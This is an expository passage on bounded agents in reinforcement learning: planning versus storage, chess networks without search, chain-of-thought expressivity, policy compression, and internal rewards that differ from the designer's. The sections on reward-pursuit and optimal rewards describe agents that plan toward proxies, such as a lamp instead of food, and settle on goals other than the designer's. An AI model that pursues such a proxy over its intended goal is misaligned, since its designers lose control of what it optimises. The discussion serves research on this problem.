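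Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct an environment where the dynamics are very simple but the best policy is too complicated for a network of reasonable size. They measure complexity by counting the straight segments in a function's graph. When the input is a single number, networks built from ReLU units, a common type, compute functions whose graphs consist of such segments. One hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 segments, and each further layer of d units can multiply that limit by d + 1.

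The state in their environment is a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half. Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole part. Action 1 does the same but also adds 2^(−H), and it carries a small penalty. H equals 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The graph of the next state has at most three pieces for each action, however large H is.

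When s is written in binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and the first digit shows whether the agent earns a reward now. For example, suppose H = 4, so γ = 0.75, and the agent is at s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110. The final 0 will reach the front four steps from now, and the agent will then earn nothing. Action 1 changes that 0 to a 1, leading to 0.0111. The extra reward is worth 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 today, which is more than the charge of 0.21. If the digit is already 1, adding to it can at best move a 1 one place closer to the front, which is worth less than the charge. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the state is 0.

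As s rises from 0 to 1, digit H + 1 keeps switching between 0 and 1, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about two million for H = 20. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the maximum also needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has a large representation gap unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in H.

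An agent that also stores the dynamics can do better. It tries every sequence of k actions in its model, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses a stored value function to estimate what the final state is worth. Each simulated step shifts the digits to the left, so the stored function no longer has to distinguish such fine differences in s. It needs 2^(H−k+1) pieces, while the number of sequences to compare is 2^k. For H = 20, the costs are:

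| Steps planned | Pieces in the stored value function | Action sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

Each extra step of planning halves the storage needed and doubles the number of sequences to search, so a small network with a little time can carry out a policy too large for it to store. The last column assumes that the agent tries every sequence. Methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrate on the sequences that look most promising, can often try far fewer.

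### How much depends on the construction

The network needs a huge number of pieces partly because it receives the state as a single number s. If its input were the list of binary digits of s, it would only have to read digit H + 1. A program could also save storage without planning. It could double s repeatedly, H times in all, dropping the integer part each time, and choose action 1 if the result is below one half. This takes almost no storage and only H steps, and the program never compares the rewards of different actions. A shortage of storage favours computing the answer over several steps, and planning is one way to do that.

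Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) prove in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that a similar gap also exists in a broad class of environments. Small logical circuits of fixed depth can compute the dynamics and rewards of these environments, but a fixed-depth circuit for the optimal action values has to be exponentially large.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with a horizon of ten steps and dynamics of at most four pieces. In 8.6 per cent of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they made the dynamics fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of the environments. In one environment whose best policy has 765 pieces, Q-learning failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of planning brought the reward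 close to the maximum.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of representational power. But a layer of 16,384 units can produce far more than 765 pieces, so part of the failure may come from training. They also say a network with H layers could represent the action values by imitating planning steps, but they found such networks hard to train even in a toy environment.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Planning four steps ahead clearly helped a simulated humanoid robot but made little difference in simpler tasks. On several other robotics benchmarks, planning sped up learning but didn't raise the final score, and a large enough network with enough training reached the best known performance without it. An environment's dynamics can also be more complicated than the best policy. For a robot working next to a busy street, modelling the traffic takes a lot of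 capacity but doesn't help if the reward depends only on the robot's arm.

### Chess without search

Chess engines normally search through many possible continuations before each move. To find out how much of the results of this search a network can store, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, about 24 years of computation for a single copy of Stockfish. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million parameters, scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies.

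Against humans in fast online games, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.) It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised them. A tournament between programs, rated on a different scale, shows what it still lacked:

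| Program | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | – | 2711 |

The transformer made occasional tactical mistakes. It also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which ends the game in a draw, because its input left out most of the game's history. In winning positions, several moves might score close to 100 per cent, so it could switch from one winning plan to another and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this by letting Stockfish choose between the top moves in such positions, so the rating of 2895 includes some help from search.

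Depth also mattered. With the same number of parameters, a small version with two layers solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles, while one with sixteen layers solved 81.3 per cent. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. Layers work one after another, so a deeper network can carry out more steps of computation in a single pass.

Two years later, storage had become much more efficient. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters to imitate the searches of Leela Chess Zero. Its design treats each square as a separate input and adapts to the way pieces move. It reaches 2374 on the tournament scale when it plays the move it ranks highest. This takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 2024 network, which must score every legal move. But better storage has not made search obsolete. The same network made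 Leela with search more than 100 points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

A single pass becomes less reliable as positions require longer calculation. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested this version of Chessformer on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one move, 92.6 per cent of mates in three and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. In 71 per cent of its failures on puzzles, it ranked the right move second, so even a search limited to its top two moves would often have considered the solution. Miłosz and colleagues also object to the "grandmaster" label given to such networks, because the ratings come from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at classical time controls.

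They also found that solving puzzles and playing well are different skills. Training the network further on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lowered its playing strength by about 260 points. The network may have lacked the capacity for both, or the training may have neglected the rest of the game.

Search can make a small network much stronger, but it does not fully make up for size. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A much smaller network trained to imitate it reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, far above the larger network's rating without search. But the larger network reached about 3,114 with only 10,000 searches per move. At that level, the small network trailed by 417 points, and searching ten times as much gained it only 176.

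Some networks fall between storing and planning. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that learns to predict future positions along with its next move. It scored 653 points higher than a similar network that predicted only the move, and 542 points higher than an agent that ran 100 simulations per move. Interpretability researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network that nobody had explicitly trained to look ahead, so a network may plan even when it plays without an external search.

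### How much training replaces how much search?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra computing in training can replace computing during play in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and varied how much they searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much computing in training allowed equally strong play with about one-fifteenth of the computing during play, until the search was down to a single position.

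Jones was surprised that computing during play could so easily be exchanged for training, since he had thought it was much less demanding. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that might come up.

At this exchange rate, extra training reduces total computing only if the agent makes enough decisions. Suppose training uses as much computing as a million moves of search. Ten times as much training adds the equivalent of nine million moves and saves fourteen fifteenths of the search on each move, so total computing breaks even after about 9.6 million moves. An agent that makes fewer decisions should search. Training also takes much more computing on larger problems. By Jones's fit, the minimum needed for perfect play grows sevenfold with each step in board size, so a 9×9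 board needs nearly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

It is less clear whether a similar rate holds for language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) described the evidence as limited, because the experiments need so many resources. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the system generates several answers and a reward model picks one. In this setting, generating more answers beats further training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that designers who expect to sample many answers should "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more data than the usual recipes recommend.

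*Learning When to Plan* (2025) finds that language-model agents do best when they plan at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step takes computation and can make behaviour unstable, because the agent keeps changing its plan. But an agent that never plans misses chances to improve its choices.

### Reasoning tokens enlarge the policy class

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of consecutive steps before it answers. Language models get round this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Each token they write (a word or part of a word) becomes part of the input for the next.

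Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then shuffles the cups many times. A transformer that can write down the ball's position after each shuffle only has to work out one shuffle at a time. If it must answer at once, it has to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles.

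Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of intermediate tokens. For an input of length n, they find:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
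| About n | Anything that a finite automaton can compute, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, the tokens record the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token stores the machine's current state, what it has just written and which way it moved. The transformer can use these records to compute the machine's position on its tape and the symbol there, so it can carry out the next step. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which log n tokens would help.

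These results concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of parameters, and they don't show whether training would find that choice. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. Later work has not changed the overall picture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate tokens put them inside TC⁰, and that unlimited intermediate tokens let them simulate any Turing machine. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites lower bounds showing that, for one type of attention, the number of tokens needed to multiply numbers or find a median grows at least linearly with the length of the input.

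So the policy class of a language model depends on its token budget as well as its parameters. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the same network can carry out policies that it couldn't if it had to answer at once. But tokens take time, and as in the earlier deadline example, a better answer is worth nothing if it comes too late.

The budget makes a large difference in practice. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that language models can complete without writing out any reasoning. This length has taken about twice as long to double as it has for models that may reason in writing. Redwood attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 (2023) to written reasoning.

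Even meaningless tokens can slightly improve a network's answers. Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51 per cent when filler such as a row of numbers came before the answer. Filler can't record intermediate results, so it doesn't let the network carry out more steps in sequence, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

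### What this means for reward-pursuit

Reward-pursuit requires predicting reward at the time of the decision, and a tight deadline leaves little time for that. If the robot in the town has to turn immediately, it will rely on its table even if it also has a map. Tight storage limits can instead favour planning. When reward can come from many places and the dynamics are simple, a model of the environment and its rewards may take much less memory than a rule for every case.

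A network can also store predictions of reward. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues predicts the chance of winning for each move and picks the highest, so within ordinary chess it chooses moves for their predicted reward. But its predictions hold only for the rules under which Stockfish made the estimates it learned from. If the aim changed to losing all one's pieces, the network would still choose moves likely to win ordinary chess. A program that searched to the end of the game would pursue reward in general, because it could follow the new aim as soon as someone changed its test for a win. In chess, though, such a search would take far too long.

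An agent that plans does not necessarily pursue reward, because it can plan towards something else. Suppose the lamp-following agent from the earlier example has a model of the room and plans its route to the lamp. It can get around furniture it has never seen, but it will still miss the food if someone moves the dispenser. Limited storage could even favour this agent over one that pursues reward, since the lamp may take less capacity to represent than whatever makes food appear. Dong and colleagues show how planning can save storage, but they assume that the agent already knows the reward function. An agent that has to learn what to plan for may settle on a proxy that worked just as well in training.

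## Why do limits on information favour simple rules?

An agent can have plenty of memory and still be unable to use everything it observes when choosing its actions. Telling two situations apart and responding differently to them takes effort, and sometimes adds very little reward. If an agent can respond to only a few differences, its best policy is to respond where doing so adds the most reward and otherwise act as usual.

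Suppose a guard operates the barrier of a car park. He earns 1 if he raises it for a car with a permit or keeps it down for a car without one, and 0 otherwise. If he checks every permit carefully, he earns 1 per car. If he can't, his best policy depends on what share of cars have permits.

### Measuring attention in bits

The mutual information between state and action measures how closely a policy attends to its situation:

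I(S; A) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)].

Here P(s) is how often state s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in that state, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. If the guard raises the barrier with the same probability for every car, the ratio in the brackets is always 1 and the information is zero. If half the cars have permits and he never makes a mistake, each action is twice as likely in the right state as overall, so he uses one bit per car.

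Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call the mutual information between states and actions policy complexity. It is measured in bits because, by a theorem of Claude Shannon's, it is the smallest average number of bits that can carry the signal from state to action without error (*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*). An agent limited to fewer bits has to make its actions depend less on the state.

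### The best policy under a cap

Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s. The agent has to maximise its average reward,

V(π) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a),

while keeping I(S; A) at or below a cap C. It is easier to charge the agent for information than to enforce the cap directly, so we look for the policy that maximises βV − I. A high β means that information is cheap compared with reward. Each cap corresponds to some β, although there is generally no formula for finding it.

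Now suppose the agent shifts a little probability from one action to another in state s. At the optimum, no such shift can help, so all the actions it uses in that state must offer the same gain minus cost. Using natural logarithms, the gain from a little more of action a is proportional to βQ(s, a), and the cost is proportional to log [π(a|s)/P(a)]. The difference between them must therefore be the same for every action, which gives

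π(a|s) = P(a) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since P(a) depends on the policy, the usual algorithm starts with a guess at P(a), computes the policy, uses the policy to update P(a), and repeats.

The factor P(a) acts as a habit. If two actions are equally valuable in some state but the agent takes one four times as often overall, it will also take that one four times as often in this state. The habit arises on its own because taking the usual action requires little information about the state. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) describes how only the habit remains as β falls to zero, while the agent always takes the most valuable action as β grows without limit.

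Policies that stay within the cap can be blended without exceeding it, unlike the fruit-picking robot's cut-offs. Small improvements therefore lead to the best policy within the cap, as long as actions don't affect which states come next.

### Two car parks

In the first car park, half the cars have permits. A guard who uses no information earns 0.5, and a perfect guard uses one bit. If he has half a bit, his accuracy q satisfies

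1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = 0.5,

which gives q ≈ 0.89. The first half bit thus adds 0.39 to his reward and the second only 0.11.

In the second car park, 90 per cent of cars have permits. A guard who always raises the barrier uses no information and earns 0.9. The perfect policy needs about 0.47 bits and earns only 0.1 more. In the first car park, the same 0.47 bits would have raised his reward from 0.5 to 0.88. The formula gives these optimal policies for the second car park:

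| Bits per car | Correct when there is a permit | Correct when there is none | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 32% | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 57% | 0.95 |
| 0.47 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

When the guard can use only a little information, nearly all his mistakes consist of doing the usual thing when he shouldn't. If each bit he uses instead reduces his reward, his best policy is to ignore permits entirely once the reduction exceeds about 0.32 units per bit. In the first car park, by contrast, the best policy uses at least a little information however large the reduction, because the first small improvement over guessing needs almost none.

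So "always raise the barrier" can be the best policy for a limited guard, but only while most cars have permits. If only 10 per cent of cars had permits, the guard would earn 0.1 with this rule and 0.9 with "never raise the barrier".

### Do people compress their policies?

Lai and Gershman tested these predictions on 200 people recruited online. They saw one of three images at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a point. Each person did three tasks, each of which compared a control condition with a changed one.

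In the first task, one image appeared 60 per cent of the time instead of a third. In the second, one key became correct for all three images, although two of them also had another equally good key. In the third, two images shared a correct key, and the time limit fell from two seconds to one. The table gives the effect of each change as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

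| Change | Information used | Average reward | Preference for the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image appears more often | No clear change | Higher (0.34) | 0.25 and 0.15 for the two rarer images |
| One key is correct for every image | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | 0.31 and 0.34 for the two images with a choice |
| Less time to respond | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | 0.32 for the image with a different correct key |

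The last column is the most informative. The reward in the second task would probably have gone up anyway, since more keys were correct. But when two keys are equally good for an image, an ordinary reinforcement learner has no reason to prefer the one that is also correct for other images. It also has no reason to favour one wrong key over another that is just as bad, as people did in the first task. The factor P(a) predicts both preferences.

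The habit also helped people with simple policies, who used the least information. Among them, a stronger preference for the common key correlated with a larger gain in reward (0.32 in the first task and 0.79 in the second). People with complex policies showed no such correlation.

The fit was far from perfect. In the second task, always pressing the shared key would have earned every point without using any information, yet people's use of information fell only slightly. Most participants also earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have, a gap Lai and Gershman attribute to other sources of error and bias. People used similar amounts of information in different tasks, but the experiment can't show whether they had reached the limit of their abilities or chosen how hard to try.

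### Resource-rational analysis

Policy compression is an example of resource-rational analysis, an approach to psychology that Lieder and Griffiths laid out in 2020. It assumes that people make the best use of their limited cognitive resources. Researchers have to specify the person's goal and environment, as in any analysis of optimal behaviour. As *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* explains, they must also specify which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each one takes. The approach resembles bounded optimality, but researchers use it to test whether people already behave like the best limited agent.

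It also offers an explanation of where heuristics come from. Suppose you're choosing between two films. The first has a better rating, while the second has a director you know and has won an Oscar. You choose the first if you go only by the most important cue, the rating, but the second if you count the points in each film's favour. Psychologists have long debated when people use such shortcuts instead of weighing all the evidence.

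Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained neural networks on many such choices to see whether these heuristics would emerge. Each task had ten choices between two options with four features each, and the network learned after each choice which option was better. The importance of the features changed from task to task. The training rewarded accurate predictions and penalised description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network's parameters.

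The resulting strategy depended on what the network could rely on in its environment:

- If the features always came in order of importance, the network used only the first.
- If higher values of every feature were always better, but their order of importance was unknown, it gave them all equal weight.
- If it could rely on neither, it learned a separate weight for each feature.

Without the penalty, a network in either of the first two environments tended to use the heuristic at first, but often moved to weighted combinations as it saw more examples. The heuristics therefore depended on both the limit and the environment. The limit also differed from the guard's. Binz and colleagues restricted the size of the program that learns the strategy, while Lai and Gershman restricted how much the action depends on the state.

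Binz and colleagues then tested the predictions on people. In the first of three experiments, 28 students predicted the winners of 30 series of contests between aliens, knowing the order in which four attributes mattered. They were right 68 per cent of the time, about as often as someone using only the most important attribute would be and less often than an ideal learner. Because accuracy alone can't identify a strategy, Binz and colleagues also compared models of people's choices. They report that, across the experiments, the vast majority of people used the predicted heuristic when they knew the order or the direction of the attributes, and that people combined the attributes with different weights when they knew neither.

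People also adapt how they plan. In one game, players steered a spider through a web of hidden gains and losses. They could click to reveal what lay ahead, but each click took three seconds. If the largest gains and losses were at the start of each path, the best strategy was to check the first step of every path. If they were at the end, it was best to follow one path to its end before looking at another. If they could be anywhere, it was best to keep exploring whichever path looked most promising. Players' clicks followed the best pattern in all three cases, but when they could click anywhere, they tended to look at nearby steps first more than was optimal.

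*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds a similar tendency outside the laboratory. Players spend longer on moves where extra thought helps more.

It is less clear how people find such strategies, since the search also takes computation, as *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out. Binz and colleagues' network avoids most of this computation when making a decision because training has already adapted it to the environment.

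### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

Critics object that a suitable cost can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose someone chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and picks the worse option 80 per cent of the time. If we may assume any default habit we like, we can choose one that makes this behaviour optimal. With β = 1, a default of picking the worse option about 92 per cent of the time is enough, because the formula then raises the probability of the better option from about 8 to 20 per cent. We can find such a default for any mixture of the two options, so this kind of explanation rules out almost nothing.

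A cap on mutual information is stricter because it requires the default to be the agent's own overall frequency of each action. If one option is always worse, no cap can make it optimal to pick that option 80 per cent of the time, because always picking the better one needs no information and is possible even under a cap of zero. The theory therefore predicts that mistakes will favour actions that are useful in other situations, and Lai and Gershman's results could have contradicted this.

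Researchers can also set the penalty for thinking before they look at the behaviour. The spider game does this in part by delaying each click. Lai and Gershman fitted a single set of parameters to each person's choices and response times across all three tasks, so they couldn't choose a new penalty for each result. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) argue that experiments also need to separate the mental effort of a decision from the time it takes. Otherwise, a person who is saving time may seem to be saving mental effort.

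These replies defend particular theories better than they defend resource-rational analysis in general. Binz and colleagues fitted the strength of the resource limit to people's choices, which makes the model more flexible. When players of the spider game looked at nearby steps too often, the researchers improved the model's fit by adding a bias towards doing so. The bias may reflect real mental effort, but until someone measures that effort separately, the bias only describes what the players did. Lai and Gershman also acknowledge evidence that people sometimes prefer more complex policies, for example in games without an explicit reward. If researchers could explain that finding too by adding another penalty to the theory, it would be hard to say what could refute it.

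### Artificial agents that pay for information

The objection has less force for an artificial agent whose designer sets the penalty for using information. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) argues that such a penalty discourages an agent from acting differently in similar states for a tiny gain. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) finds that an agent limited in bits avoids risky behaviour that takes more bits to carry out, and prefers states where it can easily predict what will happen next.

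Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, added the penalty to a standard learning algorithm. At each step, they reduced the reward by an amount that depended on how much more likely the agent was to choose that action in its current state than across all states. They tested the agent in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes in the ice and a path along a cliff. With a larger penalty, the agent used less information and earned less reward. It behaved much the same way across most of the grid, but still responded closely to its position near the holes and just above the cliff, where a mistake could lose it a lot of reward.

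They then moved the hazards after every 100 episodes, so that each agent met 20 different layouts. Agents with a larger penalty lost less reward immediately after each change, but ended up earning less in each layout. Their drop may have been smaller partly because they had less reward to lose. Simple policies may still have an advantage when the environment changes often, because an agent then spends much of its time in layouts it hasn't yet learned.

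The agents in these grid worlds still store a value for every action in every position, so their simple behaviour saves no memory. It may not save computation either. A chess program that chooses among 32 legal moves uses at most five bits per move, even if it searches millions of positions first. Lai and Gershman note that an agent that plans with a model of its environment may need no more complex a policy than one that doesn't plan.

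A cap on information therefore favours simple behaviour, but the reasoning behind that behaviour may be complex. One guard may always raise the barrier out of habit. Another may always raise it because he has studied the records, estimated how many cars have permits, and worked out that this earns the most. Both use zero bits per car and earn 0.9, so a cap on information can't favour one over the other. A limit on computation or program size is needed to favour the first guard, just as a shortage of computing time favoured the lamp-follower.

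## Can a limited agent earn more reward by pursuing something else?

An agent can plan towards something other than the designer's reward, as the lamp-follower with a model of the room does. A limited agent sometimes earns more of the designer's reward this way, though an agent without limits never can.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what internal reward an animal should have if evolution selects only for fitness. Their simulated animal lives in a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step.

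Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Under each one, an animal learned by Q-learning for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best internal reward was −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 just after it had eaten. Fitness doesn't count thirst, but this reward gave a hungry animal a reason to avoid it. Every internal reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. However, some animals were rewarded so much for not being thirsty that their fitness suffered.

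Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the general definition. Let G(R) be an agent that tries to maximise the internal reward R, and let U(h) be the designer's total reward for a history h. The optimal internal reward is

R\* = argmax E[U(h)], over all R in a given set, where h is the history that G(R) produces in its environment.

Only the goal varies, while the agent's planning, learning and memory stay the same. If the set includes the designer's reward, R\* scores at least as well as that reward, because the designer can always choose it. In bounded optimality terms, a planner that maximises the designer's reward is one of the programs the machine can run. Giving the planner another goal produces another program, which may score higher.

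The best internal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's simulations, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use a worm as bait and eat a fish, worth 1. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. An agent with between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn to fish but would have too little time to benefit, so the best internal reward favours worms and heavily penalises fish. With 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward favours fish and penalises worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. An agent with the designer's reward starts fishing only when it has about 40,000 steps, even if Sorg adds the most helpful constant to its rewards.

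### Six kinds of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate an agent's goal from its other settings, such as its planning depth and learning rate. This gives six kinds of agent, all of which they judge by the designer's reward:

| The agent's goal | The designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
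|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table widens the designer's choice, so it can't lower the best score. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. The definitions don't determine whether B or D is higher.

The paper's main claim is that B < E ≤ C for many environments and limits, so a different goal can recover some of the reward that an agent loses through its limits. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different goal. They state this as a tie between E and F, but this seems to be a slip, since their reasoning is about C and F, and Sorg's dissertation states the result for C and F. The result follows from the definitions, because the unlimited settings include the unrestricted optimum, which C can already carry out.

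Finding the best settings within the limits is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of B with E, because even if D beats A, better settings might have closed the gap without a new goal.

### Planning a few steps ahead

The first experiment puts a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows except in the left column, so each row is a dead end. A worm lies at the right end of one row. When the bird eats it, the designer's reward is 1, and a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two rows. The bird can see its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry.

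The bird learns from experience how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and uses these estimates, T, to plan d steps ahead. It values action a in state s at

Q_d(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)],

with Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.99. It takes the action with the highest value and chooses randomly between ties. If the bird looks only three steps ahead and the worm is six moves away, none of its plans reaches the worm. All its actions then tie, and it wanders at random. The longest trip between two worms takes six moves. With one step to eat and another to register the reward, planning eight steps ahead is always enough.

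Sorg and colleagues considered internal rewards of the form

β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago, 0.5 for two steps and 0.9 for ten. It therefore rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done recently. Setting β_E to 1 and β_c to 0 gives the designer's reward.

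For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best pair of weights using runs of 10,000 steps. They then compared the goal with the chosen weights to the designer's reward over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 runs. At depth 0, all actions tied under either goal, so the bird moved at random. From depth 8, the designer's reward produced the best possible behaviour. Between those depths, the bird did better with the goal with the chosen weights, and the gain was largest at intermediate depths. At some depths, changing the goal helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

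The recency term gives the bird a reason to keep moving through the rows when the worm is too far away to appear in its plans. Once the worm is close enough, the bird can plan to eat it.

### Doing worse than chance

In the second experiment, the bird can't see the worm until it is standing on it. It can plan without a depth limit, but it treats its latest observation as the full state, so its model has no record of which rows it has already checked. Sorg and colleagues compared four birds:

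| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Pursues the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Tracks its beliefs about where the worm is | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that pursues the designer's reward finds almost nothing. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck exploring the same place. The rules of the grid suggest why. Suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top row. Its model then predicts that going there leads to a worm. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance, to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but never to zero. The estimate is zero for places where it has never found a worm, so its best plan is always to try the top row again. But the new worm is in one of the other rows and will stay there until the bird eats it. The random bird does better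 because it sometimes leaves the top row.

The recency term breaks this loop. Repeating the same few moves brings the bird little reward, while the reward for moves it hasn't made lately rises towards 1, so the bird soon looks elsewhere. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. Sorg explains that the recency term needs a large weight to outweigh the model's mistaken prediction that food is nearby.

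However, the second bird also has a memory that the first lacks. To compute c, it keeps a record of when it last took each action in each state. Some of the improvement must therefore come from this extra memory, since even a little memory can help a lot. A fairer test would give both birds the record and let the first one use it in its model. The belief-tracking bird does something similar while pursuing the designer's reward, and it finds about 55 per cent more worms than the bird with the best internal reward.

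### Goals that fit the agent's weaknesses

In the third experiment, a dark room covers two cells in the middle of the grid, and the bird can't tell them apart. With the designer's reward, it repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side, expecting that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It finds 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward strongly penalises going where the bird's model predicts badly and slightly favours actions the bird has rarely tried. With this reward, the bird takes the long way round and finds 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room.

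In the fourth experiment, a fan replaces the dark room and blows the bird away from the worm 95 per cent of the time. The best internal reward raises the bird's score from 0.0335 to 0.0806. Sorg and colleagues then rounded the weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for bad predictions and 0.05 for rarely tried actions. With this one internal reward, the bird scored 0.0896 in the dark-room grid and 0.0801 in the windy one.

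So an internal reward can differ from the designer's without being fitted to one environment. This internal reward compensates for a weakness in the bird's model that appears in both grids. But the grids are small and similar, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

The fifth experiment uses an existing standard problem, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward is −1 for every step this takes. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped a Q-learning agent at every level of detail tested except the coarsest.

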